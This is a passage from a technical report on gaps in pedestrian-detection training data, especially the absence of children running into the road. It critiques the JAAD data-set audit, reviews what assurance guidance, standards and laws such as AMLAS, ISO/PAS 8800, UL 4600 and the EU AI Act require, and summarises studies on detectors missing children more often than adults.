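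### How well the verdicts hold up

The audit's overall conclusion is sound, because no plausible correction would make 46 minutes of video, four fifths of it from one Ukrainian city, sufficient for a car on British roads. But several of the individual findings are weaker than they look, which is a useful warning to anyone who has to write down what a data set lacks.

Gauerhof and colleagues misstate the number of images per video in JAAD. They write that the data set has 25 videos of people at designated and signalised crossings, and that about 82,000 images can be extracted "for each" of them. At 30 frames per second, each video would have to last about 45 minutes. York University lists 82,032 frames for the whole data set, so they must have mistaken the total for the length of one clip.

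The auditors probably counted only crossings with traffic lights when they arrived at 25 videos. Traffic lights appear in about 7% of the training frames counted above, and 7% of 346 clips is about 24. Zebra crossings appear in more than 40% of those frames, so treating the 25 as a count of all marked crossings would greatly understate how many JAAD contains.

Other findings of the audit conflict with what the makers of JAAD published. The auditors found no umbrellas, but Rasouli's labels for JAAD include one for umbrellas, and he measured how often detectors missed the people carrying them. The auditors also found no variation in the position of the sun, but Kotseruba and colleagues mention clips from sunrise and sunset in which the sun shines straight into the camera. The auditors may have used only part of JAAD, as many people do. The usual selection, which Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos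 also use in *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*, has 323 clips and leaves out those with low resolution, bad weather or darkness. Anyone who states that the data contain no umbrellas needs to note which clips were searched, and how.

At least one of the errors favours JAAD. RQ7 exists because lenses differ in distortion and other optical properties, and a detector trained on one kind of image may do worse on another. Gauerhof and colleagues passed JAAD on RQ7 because its cameras' resolution was compatible with Ego's, but they did not compare the lenses. JAAD's cameras have fields of view between 100 and 170 degrees, and the auditors note elsewhere that these were consumer cameras not normally fitted to self-driving cars. Given the reason for RQ7, it should have stayed open until someone had compared the images.

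A more basic problem is that all five completeness requirements use the word "sufficient" without giving a number. For occlusion, the auditors say only that some pedestrians are partly hidden, by gates or by the car ahead, and that synthetic examples could add more. *Is the Pedestrian going to Cross?* (2018) counts about 72,000 partly hidden boxes in JAAD, or 18% of the total, and 46,000 heavily hidden ones, or 11%. Nobody can say whether that is sufficient without a target, and the target should specify what is hiding the person, because a gate does not hide a child the way a parked van does.

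JAAD's count of runners is zero, so it falls short of any reasonable target for them, however the developer defines "sufficient". Gauerhof and colleagues suggest altering existing images, for example by changing pixel colours or the pedestrian's orientation to the camera, and using a generative model to change the weather. But these methods cannot turn a walking man into a running child, who has a different body and stride. Oversampling, which Gauerhof and colleagues suggest for scarce examples, would not help either, because it needs at least one example to copy.

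Other public data sets have gaps similar to JAAD's. Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, reviewed eight other pedestrian data sets from 2010 to 2020. Three included rain, and none reported fog or snow, though JAAD does include snow. Hsu also collected the limitations listed in the owner's manuals of eleven cars from model year 2020 with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. Seven manuals warn about small pedestrians or give a minimum height, four warn about people who appear suddenly, and two about people who run or move fast. These warnings show that manufacturers knew about the weakness and relied on warning the driver, which is not an option in a self-driving car without a driver. They do not prove that the manufacturers lacked images of such pedestrians, because a detector can have trouble with children for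 other reasons.

### Where the 50 metres come from

The verdict on distance depends on Ego's stopping distance, which Gauerhof and colleagues calculate to be around 50 metres. They assume that Ego travels at up to 60 km/h and that comfortable braking on a damp road slows it by about 20 km/h every second.

On these figures, it needs about half that. The car takes three seconds to stop, and its average speed over those three seconds is 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second:

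braking distance = 3 s × 8.3 m/s = 25 m

At a constant 60 km/h the car would cover 50 metres in three seconds, so the calculation may have left out the slowing during braking. With that included, the car would stop in 25 metres. Two other assumptions could explain the 50 metres. The other 25 metres could be reaction distance, which would give Ego 1.5 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and decide to brake. That is a long time for a computer; with the 0.4 seconds that Feifel and colleagues assumed, the total would be 32 metres. Alternatively, the car could brake more gently. If it lost 10 km/h per second, it would need 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h, and passengers would find this much more comfortable than 20 km/h per second, which is more than half the acceleration of gravity.

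So 50 metres is a reasonable requirement, but its derivation is faulty. This affects the verdict on JAAD because, according to Rasouli and colleagues, the pedestrians with behaviour labels are on average 6 to 20 metres from the car, and the bystanders 20 to 45 metres. Nearly all of them are too close if the minimum is 50 metres. If the minimum were 32 metres, many bystanders would be far enough away to be useful, although the people who cross would still be too near. A developer could therefore dispute the finding by disputing the arithmetic, which is a good reason to write it out in full.

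Data on nearby pedestrians is still useful. RQ11 requires a range of distances up to the limit, and the car has to keep detecting the person as it approaches. JAAD covers the near end of that range well, which is where dart-outs happen.

### What the detector missed

Gauerhof and colleagues also trained a detector on JAAD, using a compact neural network called SqueezeNet to classify objects and a second network to propose where they might be. For all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, its log-average miss rate (LAMR) was 29.03%. The results varied greatly with the pedestrian's height in the image and with how much of the body was hidden:

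| Height in pixels | LAMR, no occlusion | LAMR, 25–75% hidden | LAMR, over 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% |
| 75–100 | 20.22% | 28.91% | 36.49% |
| 100–200 | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% |
| 200–400 | 7.47% | 13.18% | 19.05% |
| 400–600 | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% |

For clearly visible people, the miss rate is six times lower in the 100–200 pixel group than in the smallest group. Among people 100–200 pixels tall, it doubles when a quarter to three quarters of the body is hidden. The miss rate rises again in the tallest group, perhaps because few pedestrians in JAAD are that close to the camera.

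A pedestrian's distance can be roughly estimated from their height in pixels. The camera that recorded the Kremenchuk clips produces images 1,920 pixels wide and has a 110-degree field of view. If the lens had no distortion and the 110 degrees were horizontal, an object's height in pixels would be about 670 times its real height divided by its distance. An adult of 1.70 metres would then be 23 pixels tall at 50 metres, and would reach 50 pixels only at about 23 metres. The published miss rates therefore leave out nearly everyone at the distance specified in RQ1. They measure the detector's performance on people who are much nearer, so a better result would not have shown that it met the requirement.

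By the same conversion, a child 1.10 metres tall and ten metres away is about 74 pixels high, and an adult at the same distance is 114. The table gives a miss rate of 46.78% for the child's pixel-height group and 7.96% for the adult's. These rates are only an indication, because a slightly different lens would move the child into the next group, at 20.22%, and most of the small figures in JAAD are probably adults further away.

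A separate table for snow shows, surprisingly, lower miss rates than the overall results. The rate was 39.30% in snow and 46.78% overall for small, clearly visible pedestrians, and 13.78% and 20.22% for those of 75 to 100 pixels. Contrast may be the reason. Nearly 70% of the pedestrians in JAAD wear dark clothes from top to bottom, according to Rasouli, and dark clothes stand out against white ground. Gauerhof and colleagues point out that the snow in these clips is lying on the ground, not falling. A developer who relied on these figures to cover snow would not have tested the detector in falling snow, which is harder.

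Gauerhof and colleagues do not state which images they held back from training, so the real miss rates could be higher than the published ones. Most of the clips also come from one city, so even a proper test on held-back clips would give little evidence of how the detector performs elsewhere. Gauerhof and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, writing that without more recording and labelling it is impossible to assess whether the detector meets RQ2, the requirement to work throughout its domain.

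### The case the requirements left out

All seventeen requirements rest on the assumption that people cross the road only at the crossing. Gauerhof and colleagues made this assumption before they looked at any data, and it limited which gaps they could find. They could discover that JAAD has no runners, because people may run across a crossing, but not that it has no children running out between parked cars, because no requirement covered that case.

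Suppose a developer used the audit as a checklist and sent a camera car around Britain for a year. The car films pelican crossings in fog, wheelchair users, people under umbrellas, and children running over zebra crossings, all at distances from 60 metres down to five. The developer then checks every bounding box and label. The new data set would satisfy the checklist, and a detector trained on it might be excellent at crossings. But the data set would still contain no dart-outs, and its documentation would not show that they were missing.

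The assumption also shaped the requirements. The 50-metre distance in RQ1 presupposes that the pedestrian is visible from that far away and that the car should brake comfortably. Neither is true of a child who appears at ten metres. For that case, the requirement would have to state how soon after the child becomes visible the detector must respond, and how much of the body may still be hidden at that moment. At 30 km/h a car travels 28 centimetres per frame, so a delay of five frames uses up 1.4 of the ten metres. The data would then have to include running children at close range, partly hidden by vehicles, which footage from 50 metres cannot provide.

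JAAD contains many people who cross where there is no zebra crossing or signal. Kotseruba and colleagues found that the behaviour of people who crossed away from intersections was somewhat harder for models to predict. The auditors had some footage of mid-block crossing but no reason to assess it, because their scenario did not include it.

The paper states the restriction openly, but reusing its requirements is risky. An engineer who copies them into a real safety case will probably find them thorough, and may not go back to the sentence in the scenario description that excluded most of the places where children run into the road. Reviewers of such a list should check what the scenario excludes before checking whether the data satisfy the requirements.

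### What JAAD is still good for

JAAD's makers set out to record how people negotiate with drivers, so it would be unfair to blame the data set for failing a test they never meant it to pass. However, York University's page also describes it as suitable for pedestrian detection, and the licence lets companies use it as freely as universities. That description is fair for comparing detectors on the same images, but the developer of a car still has to determine whether the images are enough for that car.

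JAAD also has strengths as training data. Rasouli trained a detector called MS-CNN several times on different parts of JAAD, each with about 6,500 pedestrian samples, and tested each version on the Caltech data set of American street scenes in clear daylight. The detector had an LAMR of 29.5% when trained only on JAAD's clear-weather clips. This improved to 22.9% when the training clips also included rain and snow, although the test images contained neither. Training on varied weather seems to have made the detector better at recognizing people even in clear weather. It did not solve the problem of detecting children, whom every detector he tried missed far more often than adults.

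Gauerhof and colleagues were not surprised that JAAD fell short. They still recommend exploring public data sets as a cheap way to refine requirements before a company pays for its own recordings. In their audit, for example, they found groups of up to 11 people at JAAD's busiest crossings and suggested comparing how well the detector finds people in groups and people on their own. If it does worse on groups, the developer knows to collect more recordings of them.

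To support this advice they cite "The garden of forking paths", a paper by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. It is better known for its warning that a researcher who adapts a hypothesis to the data will often find that the same data seem to confirm it. Likewise, a developer who watches JAAD and then settles on "at least 25 clips with traffic lights" has written a requirement that JAAD is bound to meet. Developers can use JAAD to help decide what to require, but they need other recordings to show that a detector meets the finished requirements.

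## What assurance guidance and standards require when data are missing

Once a developer knows that the recordings contain no child running into the road, someone has to document and justify the gap. AMLAS, the method from the University of York, gives the most detailed instructions for doing so. Its data stage consists of four activities, each of which produces documents that a reviewer can inspect later. Hawkins and colleagues mark the required elements with the word "shall". The passage about children is in a note, and notes and examples only clarify the requirements.

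### The four activities of the data stage

The developers start from the detector's safety requirements, which might include finding every pedestrian within 0.2 seconds of the head becoming visible. From these they derive data requirements, which must cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and state the developers' assumptions about the roads. A separate justification report explains why data that satisfy these requirements would make it possible to train a detector that meets the safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues claim only that this is possible, because no collection of images can guarantee a good detector.

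Next, the developers generate the development, internal test and verification data. They collect recordings, process and label them, and augment them with altered or artificial examples. They record their decisions in a data generation log. If they reuse an existing data set, they should explain in the log why it is valid for the new car. If they use a simulator, they should record its settings so that others can reproduce the images.

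The third activity is validation, in which the developers compare the data with the requirements. They have to justify every discrepancy, and the justification becomes part of the validation results. In the last activity, they combine all these documents into an argument. The entries on dart-outs in this table are invented:

| Document | What it records | Possible entry on dart-outs |
|---|---|---|
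| Data requirements | What the data must contain | 500 running children emerging from behind vehicles |
| Justification report | Why such data would be enough to train a safe model | How experts arrived at 500 and chose the types of vehicle |
| Data generation log | Decisions made while collecting and processing | Streets filmed, simulator settings, reasons for both |
| Validation results | How the data compare with the requirements | No real examples, 500 simulated ones, and the rationale |
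| Data argument | Claims, each linked to its evidence | The data are sufficient |

The argument follows a fixed pattern. The top claim is that the data are sufficient, and it is supported by two others, that the requirements are the right ones and that the data meet them. The second of these splits into four claims, one for each property, with the validation results as evidence.

This pattern has no place for an exception. If the requirements include dart-outs and the data do not, the claim that the data meet the completeness requirements is false, and the document cited as evidence for it records the gap. A careful developer would rewrite the claim to name the exception and add another claim, with its own evidence, that the exception is tolerable. A careless developer could instead delete the requirement for dart-outs, which would leave no discrepancy to justify. AMLAS allows developers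 to revise requirements as they iterate, so a reviewer should compare the current list with earlier versions.

### What the notes accept

Note 22 deals most directly with the absence of children from data sets. Hawkins and colleagues accept there that financial and practical constraints can make a data set less than ideal, and they require a "clear rationale" when this happens. Their example is a young child crossing in front of a fast-moving car, which may be a safety concern even though gathering data on it "is not practicable".

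The note's remark about the child is only an illustration and does not permit developers to leave children out. The duty to justify discrepancies is in the main text of AMLAS, so it applies whatever the note contains. The main text also contains a stricter rule. Where collecting enough real samples would be too dangerous or too expensive, developers "shall" augment the data, either with material derived from existing samples or with data from a stand-in for the real world. Footage of children running in front of cars is clearly too dangerous to collect, so a developer without it must give the reviewer substitute data as well as a rationale.

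The substitutes must also be justified. According to Note 23, any simulation simplifies the world, and validation requires developers to identify how it differs from the real world and demonstrate that the differences are not material to building a safe system. For a simulated dart-out, that would include showing that the detector responds to a computer-generated child much as it does to a real one.

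In Example 19, Hawkins and colleagues imagine a developer who uses JAAD to train a pedestrian detector. They describe the labelling and the range of poses as extensive but the range of crossing types as limited, and add that the developer may have to justify using the data for the intended deployment. Calling the range of poses extensive is too generous, because the 2020 audit, which Hawkins co-authored, had found no running pedestrians in JAAD. They also mention how expensive road-crossing data are and how much effort went into JAAD, which are good reasons to reuse the data set but have no bearing on whether it is sufficient.

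Note 28 covers classes that are naturally rare. Augmentation may help, but if a truly balanced set is impossible to obtain, the developers have to record the imbalance and justify using the data in the operational context. For a pedestrian detector on residential streets, that context includes children playing.

In Note 21, Hawkins and colleagues describe a hard combination of conditions, in which a car uses its high beam in fog on a rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Development data that represent normal driving are unlikely to include this case, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a good verification set should concentrate on such conditions. A child running out from behind a van at dusk is a similar combination.

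Notes 21 and 22 are hard to reconcile. Developers are supposed to include difficult cases in the verification data, but no recordings of this one exist. A gap in the verification data is more serious than one in the training data, because a model that generalises well can sometimes compensate for missing training data. AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, and evidence that covers the relevant combinations of conditions. A safety requirement that mentions dart-outs is therefore unverified if the verification set contains none, real or artificial.

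A developer can't avoid the problem by leaving out a requirement for dart-outs. In Note 6, Hawkins and colleagues observe that machine-learning developers often treat the data as the requirements, so that they don't have to specify what the system must do. This doesn't work for rare events such as accidents, for which developers must still use concrete requirements to show that the system controls the risk.

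### Explaining an absence and tolerating it

A developer who has no footage of children running in front of cars can truthfully explain that no ethics committee would allow it. This explanation does not help a reviewer decide whether the car is safe enough, because it is true whether the detector finds every running child or misses them all.

To show that the absence of this footage is tolerable, the developer needs evidence about the detector or the car, such as a test with child dummies or a speed limit beside parked vehicles that leaves enough room to stop. If that evidence is good, the reason for the gap hardly matters, because the car could be safe or dangerous whether the developer forgot to film children or had an excellent reason not to.

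AMLAS covers both why data are missing and why the gap is acceptable, but does not separate the two. Note 22 gives a reason for the absence and requires a rationale, but does not specify what the rationale must establish. An example about road signs comes closer to what a reviewer needs. In it, Hawkins and colleagues write that completeness is impossible for most practical systems, so validation should show which areas are incomplete and "why this is not problematic". Because that wording appears in an example, AMLAS does not require it.

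AMLAS provides no test for whether a rationale is sufficient. It sets no minimum amount of evidence and no condition under which a reviewer must reject a rationale. Two reviewers could read the same justification for why a data set lacks children running into traffic, reach opposite conclusions, and both be following the method.

AMLAS sets no numerical threshold, which is reasonable because Hawkins and colleagues wrote it for hospitals and aircraft as well as cars, and a single number for all of them would be arbitrary. They also expect the safety analysis of the whole system to set acceptable levels of risk before the data stage begins. But neither reason explains why AMLAS leaves open what kind of evidence a rationale needs. Hawkins and colleagues could have required every rationale, whatever the industry, to cite at least one result on how the system performs in the missing situation.

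### What changed in the 2025 journal version

Paterson and colleagues, who include the original authors, kept the four properties of good data, the three separate data sets, the log and the form of the argument. They replaced the pedestrian examples with a road-sign detector and removed the passage about the child. The wording on gaps is also weaker. The 2021 text requires a justification for every discrepancy, while the journal version has developers record the validation results along with "any rationale for their sufficiency".

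In the York team's worked example, one requirement calls for an equal number of samples of every road sign in the Highway Code. The data have too few warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so the developers merge these signs into a single class. They also discard some of the speed-limit signs because there are too many.

Merging is sensible if a car should respond the same way to deer signs and wild horse signs. But the merged class can contain a thousand deer signs and three horse signs, and the table of classes will still look balanced. The data also don't meet the requirement as written, which applied to every sign. Paterson and colleagues do not describe checking whether the detector finds each of the merged signs equally well.

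Most detectors have one class for all people, so running children are grouped with walking adults before anyone counts the examples, and a count by class cannot show that the children are missing. To find the gap, a developer has to split the class by age and movement, which is the reverse of the merging done with the wildlife signs.

Another requirement is that the data include samples of every viable combination of six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Each feature has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations for every sign, though some are impossible. The developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. But heavy rain is one level of a single feature, and the example doesn't show whether anyone looked for missing combinations.

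The images in the example come from Germany, but the car is for British roads, so the developers remove signs that Britain does not use. The remaining images satisfy the requirement that all signs be British, but they still lack the British signs that Germany does not use. A pedestrian data set could pass a relevance check in the same way if the developer deleted unsuitable clips without checking what remained.

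Four years after writing Note 22, Paterson and colleagues still had no general answer to when data are good enough. At the end of their paper, they list how to justify the desired properties of data from a safety perspective as an open question.

### ISO 21448 and scenarios nobody thought of

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the international standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers accidents that happen even though nothing in the car has broken, such as when a working camera and correctly installed software fail to recognise a pedestrian. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown, until the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria set in advance.

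*PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) cites the standard's example of an unknown hazardous scenario, in which a detection algorithm ignores a person on a skateboard because they are moving faster than the pedestrians in the training data. An algorithm could ignore a child running at three metres a second, about twice an adult's walking pace, for the same reason.

Dart-outs are a known scenario that driving instructors warn about. But a developer without data on them doesn't know how the detector will respond, and so doesn't know whether the scenario is hazardous for this car. Some variants may also be unknown, such as a child on roller skates holding a large balloon. Engineers also overlook familiar dangers. UL, a company that tests and certifies products, reports that they tend to assume pedestrians will never cross a highway.

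*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) states that ISO 21448 requires training and test data sets to be good approximations of the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. Taken literally, this requirement is of little use for rare events. If one dart-out occurs per 10,000 hours of driving, a 240-hour sample with no dart-outs is a good approximation of the real world.

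Sahu and Carlan propose collecting test data that are likely to expose defects. They first measure how well the data cover the operational design domain, then add examples where coverage is poor, and keep those on which the detector's score falls, because these reveal a weakness.

One of their measures, k-projection coverage, keeps the number of combinations manageable by checking only whether each combination of values for any k features occurs somewhere in the data. With k = 2, the six road-sign features of Paterson and colleagues give 183 pairs of values to check instead of 1,728 full combinations.

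Checking pairs can miss a dart-out. Suppose the test data include a child running across an open street, a child walking out from behind a van, and an adult running out from behind a van. All three pairs of features (child and running, child and hidden, running and hidden) are present, but no child runs out from behind a van. The developer needs at least k = 3, and k = 4 if darkness also matters.

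Some inputs will remain untested whatever data the team collects. For these, Sahu and Carlan recommend a runtime monitor, which is software in the car that detects unfamiliar inputs and restricts what the system does with them. This works well for fog, which builds up over seconds or minutes. In a dart-out, the monitor would have to react to the row of parked cars before the child appears, but it would not flag them because parked cars are familiar inputs.

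### From acceptable risk to a permitted miss rate

UL also warns that an analysis under ISO 21448 is impossible if the metrics do not map to acceptance criteria. Log-average miss rate does not map to such criteria. A value of 8% may be excellent compared with other detectors, but nobody can convert it into a number of children hit per million hours.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives the permitted probability of missing a stop sign from the analysis of the whole vehicle. That analysis sets an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which is then divided by the number of stop signs the car is likely to pass over that distance.

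The same calculation is possible for dart-outs, with an invented limit of one missed child in 10 million hours. At one dart-out per 10,000 hours, 1,000 would occur in that time:

permitted miss rate = 1 missed dart-out / 1,000 dart-outs = 0.1%

By the rule of three, the developer would need 3,000 test dart-outs without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no more than 1 in 1,000. Recording 3,000 real dart-outs would take 30 million hours.

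The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of dart-outs. If dart-outs were ten times rarer, the permitted miss rate would rise to 1%, and 300 successful tests would be enough. Assuming that children seldom run into the road therefore reduces the amount of testing a developer must do. Recordings that contain no dart-outs leave the detector untested and are only very weak evidence for this assumption, as the 240 hours behind JAAD illustrate. A reviewer should insist that the developer use the upper bound for the rate of dart-outs, which lowers the permitted miss rate.

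Missed detections also matter less for stop signs than for children. In Hawkins's example, the detector must recognise a sign in 95% of the frames within 80 metres. At 30 km/h, a car covers that distance in nearly ten seconds, so the camera takes almost 290 frames and later detections can make up for early misses. A child who appears at ten metres is in view for 36 frames at most before the car arrives, and only a detection in the first few is early enough to help.

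### ISO/PAS 8800 and the duty to report known limits

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, is the first ISO document on AI safety specifically for cars. It covers AI in the safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

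The main difference from AMLAS is what happens after a gap is found. Hawkins lists a requirement that developers identify where the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them in only part of its input space (the range of situations it has to deal with), and report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team can then take measures to compensate.

Reporting a limitation to the vehicle team is more useful than filing a rationale with the validation results. If a detector team reports that it cannot demonstrate its performance on dart-outs, the vehicle team could respond by lowering the vehicle's speed beside parked cars. But a team without test data has no failure to report and may treat that as compliance. On a cautious reading, a requirement is met only where a test has shown it, so the report should include every untested part of the input space.

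Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) describe the data requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*. The specification lists nine properties of a safe data set, compared with four in AMLAS. One of them, independence, means that successive frames of the same video must not appear in both the training and the test data. Another, completeness, expressly includes safety-critical scenarios, so data without dart-outs would be incomplete for any car that drives where children play. Gu and colleagues add that the specification mentions whether the training and test data are diverse enough in size, age and pose.

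Developers also have to carry out a safety analysis of the data set itself. About six of the sixteen pages on data in ISO's August 2024 draft cover this analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm describe four methods for this analysis, two of which suit missing scenarios especially well.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a plan. For pedestrian data, "no" prompts analysts to check whether the data set has no pedestrians at night, or no children emerging from behind vehicles. Fault tree analysis starts with the accident and works backwards. For example, it might trace a collision with a child to late braking, the late braking to the detector missing the child, and the missed detection to training data that contained no similar children.

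Either method could have found the gap that the 2020 audit could not, because neither depends on an existing list of data requirements. A fault tree that begins with "the car hits a child" quickly leads to dart-outs, but engineers who begin with "the car hits a child at the crossing" will overlook them, as the audit did.

One example requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues calls for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. The rule is precise, but 11,000 annotated images of adults on zebra crossings would meet it even if none showed a child running into traffic.

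Another sample requirement limits how much of a pedestrian may be hidden to 70%. Abbaspour and colleagues use it to demonstrate boundary testing: a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden passes and one who is 70.1% hidden fails. This rule would be harmful for dart-outs because it would reject the images that show a child at the earliest possible moment. A child 1.10 metres tall behind a bonnet 90 centimetres high is about 80% hidden. The data set would meet its requirements without giving the detector any images of a child's head above a bonnet.

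To fill a gap found in the analysis, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest adding scenes from a simulator or a generative model to the test data. They write that this provides objective evidence of safety under extreme conditions. That claim is too strong unless somebody has compared the artificial scenes with real ones, as Note 23 in AMLAS requires.

### UL 4600 and checking the rationale after launch

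UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is organised around the safety case. It lists many matters that the developer's argument must address, including the coverage of training and test data, but sets no pass mark for the vehicle. An independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and well supported. As with AMLAS, a developer may argue that a gap is acceptable, and whether the argument succeeds depends on the quality of the evidence and on the assessor.

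The standard is most useful for missing data after launch. It requires developers to define safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold on the road. For example, a developer might justify the lack of dart-outs in its data by claiming that they occur no more than once in 10,000 hours of driving. A thousand robotaxis driving twelve hours a day should then encounter at most about eight a week on average. If the fleet records 35 in the first week, the claim is wrong by a factor of about four, and the developer has to revise the safety case.

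ISO/PAS 8800 similarly provides for collecting data in the field and re-evaluating the assurance argument at intervals. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) observes that safety considerations do not always become apparent until a system operates in the real world. A rationale for missing data therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a specified measurement that would overturn it. Monitoring cannot replace evidence before launch, because the fleet's response to children would then first be tested on a real child.

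### What is binding in late 2026

None of these documents is law. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, industries from healthcare to transport use the method and new standards refer to it. But Hawkins and colleagues offer AMLAS as guidance only and accept no responsibility for losses from its use. The ISO documents and UL 4600 are also voluntary, unless a carmaker writes them into a supplier's contract or an authority requires them. The word "shall" in these texts binds only those who claim to comply.

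The European Union's AI Act imposes a legal duty to deal with data gaps. Article 10 covers high-risk AI systems trained on data and requires their data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data sets must also suit the geographical and behavioural setting in which the system will operate. Developers must identify gaps that prevent compliance and determine how to address them. Article 10 is stricter than Note 22 in one respect, because it requires a plan for dealing with the gap, not just an explanation of its origin.

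Article 10 of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to type-approved cars, which an authority approves as a model before sale. Section B of the act's Annex I lists the EU's vehicle-approval laws, and the act exempts products under those laws from nearly all its duties, including Article 10. Instead, the European Commission must take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The Commission first adopted its rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, two years before the AI Act, so Article 10 can affect these cars only through later rules.

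Article 10 would probably apply directly to a camera system that holds the traffic lights red while a child is still on the crossing, because the act classes safety components for managing road traffic as high-risk. Oddly, it would not apply directly to the detector in a car waiting at those lights.

The United Nations working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. Countries have six months to object to a new regulation, so even if the forum adopts it in June, it could not take effect before about the start of 2027. It would bind manufacturers in countries that apply it under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan but not the United States.

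The draft regulation requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, present a safety case, and monitor its vehicles after sale. An approval authority would review the safety case, including any explanation of missing scenarios, and could refuse approval if the evidence was too weak. The authority would still have to decide for itself what evidence is sufficient.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Gardner's *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety* describes it as a framework for which the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles has to develop the detailed requirements. The government aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

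These rules must serve the standard already set by the act, which requires the government to write a statement of safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers have rarely had to react to a child running into the road, so missing data would not in itself put a car below the standard. But a careful driver slows down on a narrow street with parked cars and a football on the pavement. If a car did not do the same, its manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the gap in its data was harmless.

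The act also makes it a criminal offence for companies responsible for authorised vehicles to give false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information they have to provide. Once these provisions are in force, a company could face prosecution if it knew its detector had never been tested on running children and left this out when the authorities required it. It would risk only a refusal if it disclosed the gap but justified it poorly.

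## Tests of whether detectors miss children more often than adults

Researchers have labelled the ages of people in ordinary street images and found that, on average, detectors miss children more often than adults. A developer without footage of children running into the road may argue that a detector trained mostly on adults will find them anyway, and these studies tested an easier version of that claim. The reason for the higher miss rate matters to a developer because it determines whether a sharper camera, more images of children or images of running children would help.

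### The audits of 2019 and 2023

In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) took the published results of 33 detection methods on the INRIA Person data set, a collection of street photographs, and marked each person in the test images as a child or an adult. Only 7% of the 589 people, about 41, were children. Of the 33 methods, 27 (82%) missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 best performers.

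The detectors Brandão tested missed children more often than adults, by about 4 percentage points on average and about 7 for the top 24. Brandão gives the average difference as "0.04 percentage points", but the 0.04 must be a fraction. The same table puts the miss rate for children at 1.31 times the rate for adults. With a gap of only 0.04 points, that ratio would mean that the detectors missed about one adult in 800, and detectors of the time were far less accurate than that.

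Four percentage points amount to fewer than two of the 41 children. The agreement among the top 24 methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all tested on the same children, and a few difficult photographs could have caused all of them to miss. Only two of the 33 methods were deep neural networks, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight deep-learning detectors on images from four driving data sets, with 19,524 adults and 591 children. Two annotators judged each person's age group by eye, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. The annotators agreed closely, but no one knew the pedestrians' real ages, so a tall thirteen-year-old may well have been labelled an adult.

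| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21 | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 21 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 30 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 30 | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 13 | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 17 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 13 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 17 | 1.4 |
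| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20 | 1.8 |

Li and colleagues summarise this as a miss rate "20.14% higher" for children, by which they mean 20.14 percentage points. A relative increase of 20.14% over the adult rate would give 28.5%, but the average miss rate for children is 43.89%, which is 85% higher than for adults.

This gap is too large to be an accident of sampling. Faster R-CNN missed 154 of the 591 children (26%, with a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 30%), compared with 5% of adults. Its overall miss rate is 5.9%, so a developer who reported only that figure would hide nearly all of the problem.

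The results for bad conditions are much less certain because the samples seem to be small. At night the average miss rate rose to 63% for children and 38% for adults, but the published percentages are consistent with a total of only 71 children at night and 20 in rain. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias, because three detectors no longer show a statistically significant gap. However, the average gap is 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather, so the loss of significance reflects lower statistical power rather than a smaller gap.

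### Legs, viewing angle and hidden joints

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, studied posture on a far larger scale, though without age labels. They used EuroCity Persons Dense Pose (ECP-DP), a set of images from 31 European cities in which annotators marked 17 joints on each pedestrian and noted which were hidden. The test covered 194,909 people taller than 60 pixels. Software used the joints to determine each person's posture, classing the legs as open if a knee was bent by more than 12 degrees or the legs were clearly spread from the hips, and as closed otherwise.

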